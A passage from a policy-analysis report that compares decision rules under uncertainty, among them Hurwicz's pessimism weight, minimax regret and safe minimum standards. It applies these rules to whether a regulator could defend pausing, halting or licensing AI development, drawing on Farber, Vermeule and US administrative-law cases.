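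That article applies the rule to climate change. Farber supposes a worst case that costs $1,000 trillion and a best case in which warming brings a $1 trillion benefit. With a weight of only 1% on the worst case, doing nothing has a weighted loss of about $9 trillion, so even a very optimistic government should spend heavily on prevention. For nanotechnology, which might also bring enormous benefits, he thinks the rule supports some caution but probably not efforts to hold back research. AI combines a worst case like that of climate change with a best case like that of nanotechnology, so the choice of weight is likely to matter more.

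Other methods in the survey require more information or a different kind of judgement. One model, by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, applies when officials are unsure which set of probabilities is right but can say how plausible each set is. Farber thinks judging that plausibility may be impossible under true uncertainty. In Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed, analysts use a computer to test policies under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then redesign the policies where they fail. Changing one number at a time is a very small version of this exercise.

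A safe minimum standard reverses the order of the bounded-cost rule. Officials first discard any option that is too dangerous and then choose the most attractive of the rest. If the standard is that no outcome may be worse than −200, only the pause and the halt remain, and officials choose the pause because it costs much less. If the standard is −100, only the halt remains, and officials choose it whatever it costs.

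| Rule | What the regulator must supply | What a critic can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A probability for each case | Where did the probability come from? |
| Equal probabilities | A list of cases | Why divide the cases this way? |
| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Why ignore the cost? |
| Bounded-cost rule | The worst outcomes, the sacrifices and a limit | Why this limit? |
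| Minimax regret | Every outcome for every option | Who chose the options? |
| Hurwicz's rule | The best and worst outcomes and a weight | Why this much pessimism? |

### Which rule could a regulator defend?

Expected value is the easiest rule to defend if the regulator can show that the probability falls within one of the ranges, even without knowing it exactly. Plain maximin and equal probabilities are the hardest to defend, because a tiny benefit can decide the choice under maximin, and an arbitrary choice of categories can decide it under equal probabilities.

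Britain's electricity system operator uses minimax regret, under the name Least-Worst Regret, to decide how much generating capacity to buy. Even so, the operator adjusts the result by adding a risk premium, a decision the government's Panel of Technical Experts (2026) supported in its latest report. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the same rule to compare 100 climate policies across 100 possible states of the world. TU Delft's slides recommend it for elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. For AI, though, the regulator would have to fix the list of options before applying the rule, and developers would have a strong incentive to propose additions.

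American regulators get little help from official guidance. Under the White House budget office's 2003 instructions, agencies should present a range of scenarios when they cannot judge how likely each one is. Farber objects that the instructions don't explain how to develop the scenarios or what to do with the results. The office replaced the instructions in 2023 but reinstated them in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

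An American regulator might also have to defend its choice in court. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2017) argues that neither the law nor rationality generally requires agencies to assume the worst. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that stored nuclear waste would never leak. In 1989 it upheld the repeal of a regulation that required agencies to analyse worst cases, because such analysis overemphasised highly speculative harms.

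Lower courts have sometimes been less tolerant. When the Fish and Wildlife Service removed Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the list of threatened species, nobody knew how the bears would cope with the loss of an important food. An appeals court rejected the decision in 2011 for lack of evidence that the population would remain stable. Vermeule thinks this was a mistake, because there was no evidence either way. He considers any choice of pessimism weight arbitrary, and thinks judges should not demand reasons that no one can give. He wrote when courts still deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges would now decide for themselves whether Congress had authorised a pause on AI.

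Farber wants agencies to explain which method they used and why, and Vermeule says that explanations eventually run out. A regulator can address both points by showing how much the decision depends on the arbitrary choice of pessimism weight. In the original table, every weight between 4% and 67% leads to the pause, so the regulator only has to explain why the weight should fall in that range. After the medical change, the range shrinks to about 18% to 55%, and a critic who prefers a weight of 10% has a reasonable case for licensing.
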